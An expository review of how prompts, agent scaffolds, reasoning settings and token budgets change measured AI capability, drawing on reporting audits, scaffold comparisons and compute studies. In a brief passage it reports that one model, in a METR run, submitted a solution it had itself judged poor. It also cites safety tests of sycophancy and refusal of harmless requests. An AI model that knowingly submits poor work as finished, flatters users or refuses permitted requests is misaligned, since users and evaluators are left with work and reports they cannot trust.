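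Researchers still find the same split, for example in the "inarticulate gap" across 101 languages and in the false-belief test, which psychologists use with children. In one version, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is away, and the child is asked where Maxi will look. According to van Duijn and colleagues, a base model (one not trained to follow instructions) may fail because it can't answer in the required format, yet still give the correct ending a higher probability. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tested 17 models from six families by comparing the probabilities of preset endings. It took the more probable location as the model's answer, so the models didn't need to follow instructions.

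But reading probabilities is also a mode, and it can be unfair. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used it on 41 open models, all with the same text. This may have put the instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, because their developers had trained them to answer questions rather than complete sentences. The researchers therefore retested 21 of the models with questions in each model's own format. A base model may do better with one method and its instruction-tuned version with the other, so neither method measures competence directly in every model.

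Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment on two 7-billion-parameter models, in which Zhu and others used small classifiers to predict from this activity what a character in a story believed and, separately, what was actually true. When the researchers altered the activity, the models' answers changed. This is stronger evidence than a correct answer alone, because the activity seems to help produce the answer. However, a later study by Bortoletto and others found that irrelevant changes to the prompt could disturb how models represented other people's beliefs. What researchers find inside a model may therefore also depend partly on the mode.

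### Whether a capability can belong to the model alone

On the relational view, a capability claim is incomplete without its mode. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability this way, as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". For example, "Qwen3-8B can solve school mathematics problems" is incomplete until someone adds the prompt, the token limit and the rest of the mode. The advantage is that another evaluator can check every complete claim, and nobody has to argue about hidden abilities that no test has brought out.

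The drawback is that people want test results to tell them about situations that nobody has tested. If a capability exists only in a mode, it is unclear why success with one prompt should lead anyone to expect success with another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The simplest statistical model of this kind gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

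P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability θ equals the difficulty b succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 units higher succeeds 88% of the time. The mode could count as extra difficulty in this formula. A bad prompt would then add the same amount to b for every model, and each model would keep a single θ.

Wei and colleagues' algebra results don't fit this simple picture. Written working raised GPT-3's score but lowered LaMDA's, and no single change in difficulty can do both. Adding a second ability, such as writing useful working, may well preserve the idea of a hidden property, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* allows for a profile of several abilities. But an evaluator would still have to take the mode into account to predict a score, because different modes call for different abilities.

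Now suppose someone claims that a model succeeds in every reasonable mode. No particular mode appears in this claim, yet it says something useful about the model. GPT-5, for instance, scored at least 95.5% on Ku's law school questions with all three prompts and also with reasoning switched off. The high score clearly doesn't depend on one lucky prompt. If E is the set of reasonable modes and r is the score that counts as reliable, there are two different claims to make:

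- The model can do the task in some mode: max over e in E of S(m, e) ≥ r.
- The model can do the task in every mode: min over e in E of S(m, e) ≥ r.

The conditional analysis makes a claim of the first kind, with the extra condition that the model is trying. Both kinds of claim are about the model, but whether they are true depends on E. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B scored above 90% on GSM8K with a cap of 1,024 tokens, about half that with 256 and almost nothing with 8. If r is 90%, the first claim is true and the second is false. The second becomes true if we exclude the two lower caps as unreasonable. Excluding the 8-token cap seems fair, because no sensible user would choose it. The 256-token cap is less clear, because a company might want short, cheap answers. Deciding which caps are reasonable therefore means deciding what the model is for, which its weights don't determine.

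The strongest version of the relational view goes too far. Water boils at different temperatures at different pressures, but how its boiling point changes with pressure is still a fact about water. Likewise, the whole function S(m, e) is a fact about the model, and so is a capability curve, which shows part of that function. A single score is a fact about the model only together with its mode, just as 100°C is water's boiling point only at sea-level pressure. The relational view still supports a weaker rule, that anyone who makes a claim about a model should state the mode or range of modes it covers.

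Reporting the mode matters most for negative results. Reliable success in one stated mode shows that the model can do the task in some mode, unless the success is a coincidence, but no number of failures can rule out a better mode. Readers can't judge how strong the evidence is unless they know which modes the evaluators tried.

### How often published papers leave out the mode

Readers of scientific papers often don't know whether a model's reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the 4,766 papers they had in full text, 524 were on models that could reason, and 111 of those (21.2%) stated whether reasoning was on. Of the 1,044 abstracts on such models, only 23 (2.2%) did so.

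How often papers reported other settings varied widely. Of the full texts, 71.9% described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that could use tools said whether the models had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

Many papers also leave the model's name out of their conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. They imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A journalist then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads the headline cannot tell how weak the test was.

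The models tested in papers are often well behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the highest-scoring model in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year, while the best models improved by about 12.5 points a year.

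The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the other tests took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if the delay was zero and 3.83 if it was a year. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model that has a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. These papers may not be typical, since medical papers give a date far more often than coding papers do. Still, the typical study may not be 10 points behind.

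Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether researchers who reach negative conclusions tend to use weaker models and found no clear difference. The models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the best models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

The audit has other weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified the papers and extracted the details. The search probably caught only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two main topic areas where this was checked. Two people who coded a sample by hand agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one, and the study continued even though its own rules required it to stop. Fixing these problems probably wouldn't raise the 21.2% figure to a majority. But the audit measures only what papers report and didn't repeat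 their experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or mode.

### How the losses multiply

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much a weak setup might matter with SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software bugs. They start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and make nine changes for the worse, each of which keeps a certain share of the performance. Multiplying the nine shares gives

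G = g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉ ≈ 0.12.

About 12% of the original performance remains, which would be a score of 9.9%. Four of the shares are known, along with the models whose scores they compare:

| Change | Share kept | Models compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
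| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |

These four factors multiply to about 0.29, so the other five must multiply to about 0.42, an average of 0.84 each. Apart from the scaffold and perhaps the tools, no single loss looks large, but together they remove almost nine tenths of the performance.

The calculation is only an illustration, partly because the model changes along with the setting. The scaffold step also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the older model would have kept 80% of the score in the same scaffold, the scaffold's own share would be 0.53 / 0.80, or about 0.66, rather than 0.53. The reasoning step also changes the model, so it doesn't show the effect of switching off reasoning in Opus 4.6.

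Multiplying the shares also assumes that removing a setting leaves the same share of the score whatever the other settings are. Suppose a model scores 80% with both tools and reasoning, 56% without tools and 56% without reasoning. It keeps 70% of its score in each case, so multiplication predicts 80 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%, without either. But if reasoning mainly helped the model use its tools, removing it would do little further harm once the tools were gone, and the real score might be 54%. The combined loss can also be larger than multiplication predicts. The only way to find out is to test the same model with both settings removed.

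Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge both problems. Only the first three shares come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and the other six are estimates from the closest public comparisons. Nobody measured the final 9.9%, so 0.12 is no basis for correcting a published score.

### A checklist for reporting the mode

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist meant to reduce missing details in papers that test language models. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of three core items: the exact model version, the level of AI the paper claims to represent (such as the best available or a cheaper model in common use), and whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option. Reporting these items would take about two sentences in a typical paper.

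The other items include the date of the tests, the company that ran the model, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy, sampling settings and the number of runs per question. Authors also have to name any human or other comparison and check that their conclusions match their evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor see the checklist as an addition to existing medical reporting standards and a stand-alone guide for studies those standards don't cover.

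The proposal isn't finished. The separate specification would require rejecting papers that omit the model version or the test date, while the paper's rule uses the three core items. The paper's authors haven't reconciled the two rules. They also don't know whether journals will adopt the checklist or whether it would change which models researchers test. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028.

A completed checklist wouldn't guarantee a good test, since authors can accurately describe a poor prompt. The checklist may also leave out things that matter. None of the 13 titles mentions the rule for scoring answers, which made a large difference in Verma's experiment.

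## How much the agent software changes the result

Published estimates of how much the scaffold changes a model's score range from less than 1 percentage point to nearly 50. The larger the typical effect, the more it matters when a paper doesn't name its scaffold.

### What a scaffold does during a task

Suppose a program gives wrong dates in leap years, and a language model has to fix it. The model only produces text, so the scaffold has to turn that text into actions. One of the simplest designs is ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again:

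1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes a command, for example one that runs the program's tests.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the model's output, runs it on an isolated computer and captures the result.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a failed test for 29 February, to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
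5. The model opens the faulty file, edits it and reruns the tests, one action at a time.
6. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of budget.

Even this loop involves choices that can affect the score. If the tests print 10,000 lines and the scaffold keeps only the first 200, the model may never see the error message it needs.

Triframe, a scaffold that METR uses, calls the model several times before each action. One copy of the model writes advice on strategy. Several copies then propose actions, and further copies compare and rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the proposal with the highest rating. In the leap-year example, one copy might propose rewriting the function at once, another running the tests first, and a third searching for other date functions. If running the tests gets the highest rating, the scaffold runs them and starts the process again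 with the results.

Triframe can catch a bad action before it does damage, but it needs more computation. With one adviser, three proposers and two raters, every action takes six calls to the model, so a repair with 20 actions takes 120 calls instead of 20. The raters are also copies of the model that made the proposals, so they may miss the same errors.

### Studies that found large effects

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds and registered the predictions before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models up to three times on each of 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones. The scaffolds were:

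- ReAct
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one copy of the model divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews progress and decides whether the work is finished
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out runs that crashed because of a known software fault.

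| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest gap was for Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Counting crashed runs as wrong answers shrinks this gap from 28 points to 14. The crashes came from a fault affecting Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages, and mostly hit the two scaffolds with a planner. Counting them penalises those scaffolds for a fault unrelated to their design. But leaving out the crashed runs may remove some of the hardest questions, which probably need more web pages. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

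The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the 28 points partly reflect the tools. The two scaffolds with a planner had the same tools, but Gemini scored 75.2% on the harder questions with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% with planner-then-executor, which suggests that the design of the loop matters too. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, which may have exaggerated the benefit of a scaffold that makes the model plan first.

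Even larger gaps appear on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in several scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites its results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for fixing software, and 34% with HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5's gap is 17 of the 50 tasks, too many to put down to chance.

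Developers submit results from their own scaffolds to the public SWE-bench leaderboard. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the median spread there is 15.6 points between scaffolds running the same model and 12.0 points between models in the same scaffold. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, one scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in three submissions, presumably because its developers kept changing it. A scaffold's name therefore doesn't identify the software without a version number.

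### Studies that found small effects

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, so critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by testing them in its own, simpler scaffolds. In February 2026, METR checked this by measuring time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe.

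METR used a bootstrap to see how much chance might matter, redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating the time horizons for each draw. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. For each model, METR had used whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit that model better, so the commercial products were compared with fairly strong baselines.

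One possible reason the commercial scaffolds did no better is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's tasks have no user. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might improve these results moderately. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation for Claude Code, because quadrupling its token budget barely changed the preliminary result.

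*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The scaffolds differed by at most 8 points in tasks solved, but by a factor of about 40 in tokens used per solved task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
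| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The 40-fold difference may be partly a token-counting error. Goose's total for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That looks too low if it includes the earlier text that the scaffold resends every turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how tokens are counted may contribute to the gap. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode report their tokens in the same way, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many as OpenHands-SDK.

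The scaffolds also failed in different ways, with similar patterns for both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted plausible but wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A person supervising the agent would notice these differences even where the pass rates are equal.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 642 software tasks and three open-weight models, each run in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

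| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Hard tasks solved, out of 51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43, 44, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 29, 21, 32 |

Scores varied across scaffolds by about 1 point for GLM-5.3, under 2 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Most of these tasks are now easy for the models, so there was little room for a scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 11 more in OpenCode than in Pi, a gap of 22 points. Fifty-one tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but this gap is closer to Starace's results than the full-set figures are.

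### Why the results conflict

Some scaffolds lower scores because they damage the task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal of harmless requests. The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer. The rate was only 68.6% with map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers.

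Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually removed the options when it split up the questions. To test whether this explained the drop, Gringras put the options back into every copy's prompt for 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered none. The missing options seem to explain much of the drop for most models.

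Gringras also tested the effect of the answer format without splitting any questions. On matched questions, models avoided sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of free-text answers. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 85.4% with multiple choice to 76.2% with free text. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model scored the free-text ones, so some of this difference may come from the grading. An evaluator who compares a multiple-choice test of a bare model with a free-text test of an agent could easily mistake the format's effect for the scaffold's.

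ReAct had a negligible effect in this experiment, but that may not hold for practical tasks. The models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. In the rest, the loop ended after a single answer, so the models worked almost as they would without a scaffold.

A scaffold can also be poorly suited to a task without damaging it, which may be why HAL's generalist scaffold did so much worse than SWE-Agent at fixing software. METR, by contrast, compared four scaffolds that were all capable of long programming tasks. A study that includes a weak or unsuitable scaffold will usually find a larger spread than one that compares only good scaffolds.

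Small samples can produce large spreads by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* covers three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Each combination of model and scaffold ran once on 15 tasks, so the reported shift of 0.267 in reward amounts to only four tasks. The noise from a single trial was about 0.133, or two tasks.

Luck alone could produce a gap of this size. If all four scaffolds were equally good and a model had an even chance of solving each of the 15 tasks, the best of four independent scores would on average be about 0.27 above the worst. Using the same tasks in every scaffold reduces this expected gap, while picking the largest of three models' gaps increases it. The τ-bench result is therefore weak evidence of any scaffold effect, and the paper presents it only as an estimate.

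Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software tasks, twice in each of three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. They conclude that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between similarly capable models.

Dan and colleagues found the opposite. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded and the scaffold explained 0.3%, with most of the rest due to the task and to chance. The two results are compatible because each ratio depends on which models and scaffolds were compared, so neither is a general measure of how much scaffolds matter. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and deliberately made their scaffolds unequal, from a bare loop to one with error recovery and self-checks. Dan and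 colleagues used three scaffolds that developers already work with, and one of their models, Inkling, was much weaker than the other two. Without Inkling, the average difference between the models would be about 0.9 points, roughly the same as the differences between scaffolds.

### Differences between tasks

A scaffold probably matters most when it changes what the model can see or do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 read images at a rate of 3% in the Claude Code scaffold and 62% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Failures caused by workarounds accounted for much of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy.

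Two scaffolds with similar averages may also solve different tasks. If someone could pick the best scaffold for each CORE-Bench task in advance, both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would score 100%, though some of that gain is probably luck. Vats and Golev found a similar pattern. OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing new software, compared with 38% for the other two scaffolds. This category had only eight tasks, so the difference might not appear in a larger test.

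Scaffolds don't always make a large difference on long tasks, even though such tasks give them more opportunities to help or hinder. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks, using Claude Code, each model's own scaffold and the open-source OpenCode. Changing the scaffold changed a model's best score in three runs by no more than 0.035. The average of three runs changed more, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own scaffold. The scaffold seemed to affect a model's consistency more than its best performance.

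### Models trained with one scaffold

Fine-tuning can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tests open models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Developers had fine-tuned several of the models mainly on records of agents working in OpenHands.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B before this training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
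| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The training raised Qwen3-30B's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands but by only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. An evaluator who used only mini-swe-agent would have missed most of the improvement. SWE-Lego's score fell even more sharply, from 52.6% in OpenHands, the scaffold it was trained in, to 8.4% in OpenCode. These models probably learned how to use OpenHands as well as how to fix software.

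Companies may do something similar with their own products. *SWE-Test* (2026) tests whether models can find inputs that reach vulnerable parts of a program. Kimi K2.6 scored 16.7% in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% in Terminus 2, a neutral scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in its developer's scaffold and 0% in Terminus 2. Kimi made more tool calls in Terminus 2, so its lower score there wasn't due to doing less. However, two comparisons aren't enough to separate the effect of training from the quality of the scaffolds. METR's results also show that a model doesn't always do better in its developer's product, although METR notes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

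### Whether better models depend less on the scaffold

A better model might need less help from its scaffold because it can plan, check its work and recover from errors by itself. Scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to support this. Guo and colleagues report that scores varied across scaffolds by 15.6 points for GPT-4o (23.2% to 38.8%), 20.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6% to 53.6%), and 4.4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (73.2% to 77.6%).

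Score differences between scaffolds tend to shrink as scores approach 100%, and comparing the odds of success partly corrects for this. The odds with the best scaffold are 2.1 times those with the worst for GPT-4o, 2.3 times for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.3 times for the Opus models. The scaffold seems to have mattered less for the Opus models even after this correction. But the difference also depends on which scaffolds people tried with each model, and developers may have stopped using the worst scaffolds by the time the Opus models came out.

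Starace predicted that the most capable models would show smaller gaps but had to reject the prediction. Within Anthropic's family, the gaps on the easier questions did shrink with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions they were 26, 22 and 28. Opus could answer most of the easier questions in any scaffold, but on the harder ones it benefited more than any other model from having a planner. A weak model may be unable to carry out a good plan and so gain little from extra structure. Haiku did worst on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, scoring 22.6%, while Gemini did best on the harder questions with the same design.

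The two sets of results suggest that scaffolds matter less as a model masters a kind of task, but can matter again on harder tasks. The evidence that they matter again is weaker because it comes mainly from Starace's runs without reasoning. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 always reason before acting, which may give them some of the benefit that Opus 4.7 got from a planner. Repeating the experiment with reasoning on would test this.

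### Whether the ranking changes

A scaffold can change every score without changing which model ranks first. In the HAL results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 34 points lower with the generalist scaffold, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22 points. The three models in *Beyond Final Scores* also kept the same order in every scaffold.

The order of models is less stable when their scores are close. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each pair of models kept the same order between each pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of nine cases. The models were often only 2 or 3 points apart on 100 tasks, so chance could easily have caused some of the reversals. In Starace's results for the harder questions, GPT-5.5 was about 7 points ahead of Gemini with ReAct and about 4 points behind it with planner-then-executor. These differences are larger, but they are still uncertain with only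 86 questions.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed HAL's results to estimate how well a ranking of models in one scaffold would hold in another. Its measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is near 1 when two scaffolds put the models in the same order and near 0 when the scaffold largely determines the order. It ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across the benchmarks. HAL has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark, and not every model ran in all of them, so the individual estimates are rough.

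More tasks can't fully solve this problem. Let V be the variance in the models' average ability across scaffolds, and W the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With k scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the ranking is

R = V / (V + W/k).

If V and W are equal, R is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.75 with three. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points adds nothing to W, because the order stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings in their data by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, with each model in its own scaffold, are already reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. The evidence is therefore much better for choosing a finished product than for deciding which model is best.

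A scaffold can also make models look equal by doing the work for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent downloads trade records page by page, retries after errors, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original scaffold did all of this itself. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these steps to the models and graded the submitted records against the correct ones, average scores ranged from 0 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.974 for Claude Fable 5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had to change the grading, because the original scorer gave invented records as many points as real ones.

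### Calls to disclose the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark result to come with a Harness Card. The card would describe:

- where the agent runs and its limits on steps and time
- its tools and their error messages
- how the scaffold selects and shortens the text the model sees
- the control loop, including rules for retries
- what the scaffold records
- how it checks the model's work
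- what the agent may do without human approval.

Vats and Golev would accept comparisons between models either in one shared scaffold or in a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds. They would also have leaderboards rank each pair of model and scaffold, and report tokens, idle turns and types of failure next to the pass rate.

Disclosure takes little effort, and it helps both customers, who buy the model and scaffold together, and researchers who want to compare models. But a card can show only that two scaffolds differ, not how much the difference changes the score. Companies may also be unwilling to describe their commercial scaffolds in full, and an update can make a card out of date.

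Starace suggests that evaluators run at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a result depends on the first. This roughly doubles the number of runs. Dan and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds, and the full grid took 5,778 runs. An evaluator with a fixed budget could instead run half as many tasks in two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that this would often rank the models more reliably than running all the tasks in one scaffold.

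## How much the compute budget changes the result

A scaffold can keep a model working on a task for minutes or for days, so evaluators usually limit the run with a token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. On a medical test, scores barely changed when AISI allowed more than 600 times the usual budget.

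### One long attempt or several short ones

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 10 million tokens to repair a large program. Serial compute means using them all on one attempt, so the model can read more of the code, test a repair and try again if it fails. Parallel compute means dividing them among separate attempts, such as ten of 1 million tokens each. Starting afresh helps if the model tends to commit to a bad idea early, but if every working repair takes at least 2 million tokens, all ten attempts will fail.

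Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

This calculation works for a single task but not for an average over many. Suppose a model averages 5% on a benchmark. If its chance is 5% on every task, 50 attempts raise the score to 92%. If its chance is 10% on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, they raise it to only about 50%. Evaluators therefore estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If c of n attempts at a task were correct, the estimate is

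pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Which approach works better can depend on the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80.0% of the tasks, while a single agent that revised its program after feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 77.8% and the single agent solved 93.3%.

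*SEAR* (2026), which has models write and improve programs for robots, suggests that one long session does better when a short attempt would end before the model's first success. On the hardest tasks, some models needed more than 40 minutes to succeed at all, and dividing two hours into three attempts lowered their scores by 5 to 24 points. In other cases, the three shorter attempts scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher than the single session.

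### Picking out the correct attempt

Pass@k measures a usable ability only where someone or something can pick out the correct attempt. If a model gives 50 different diagnoses and one is right, a patient who can't tell which one is no better off. If the model writes 50 programs, a programmer with good tests can run them all and keep the one that passes.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much this selection matters. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems and then chose one to submit. The chance of a correct submission is

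P(correct submission) = P(at least one correct program) × P(choosing a correct one | at least one exists).

GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55. For 27 of the remaining 33, it did not return a usable choice. When Yang and colleagues used the first program in such cases, the total rose to 78. When they ignored the model's choice and took the program that passed most of the examples in the problem statement, the total rose to 87. For all five models together, that rule raised correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500, close to the limit of 457.

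Mathematics problems don't come with examples to test an answer against. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 31 of 60 problems with a single attempt at each. With three attempts, it found the correct answer at least once for 38 problems but submitted the correct answer for only 30.

### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) is AISI's broadest study of token budgets. It covers six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) run on five benchmarks in the same ReAct scaffold. Earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks bring the total to 12 models.

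Three changes allowed the models to use more compute:

- Each attempt had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- When the text in a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns. It could then continue past the limit of its context, though it might lose details.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A second model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

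The models made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. With feedback, they learned whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. Without feedback, they learned only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it.

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it reached its best score. This gives a capability curve without separate runs at every budget. If attempt i reached its best score sᵢ after κᵢ tokens, the average score of N attempts at budget B is

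S(B) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ, summed over the attempts with κᵢ ≤ B.

For example, if three of five attempts succeed after 0.4, 3 and 9 million tokens and the other two never do, the score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million.

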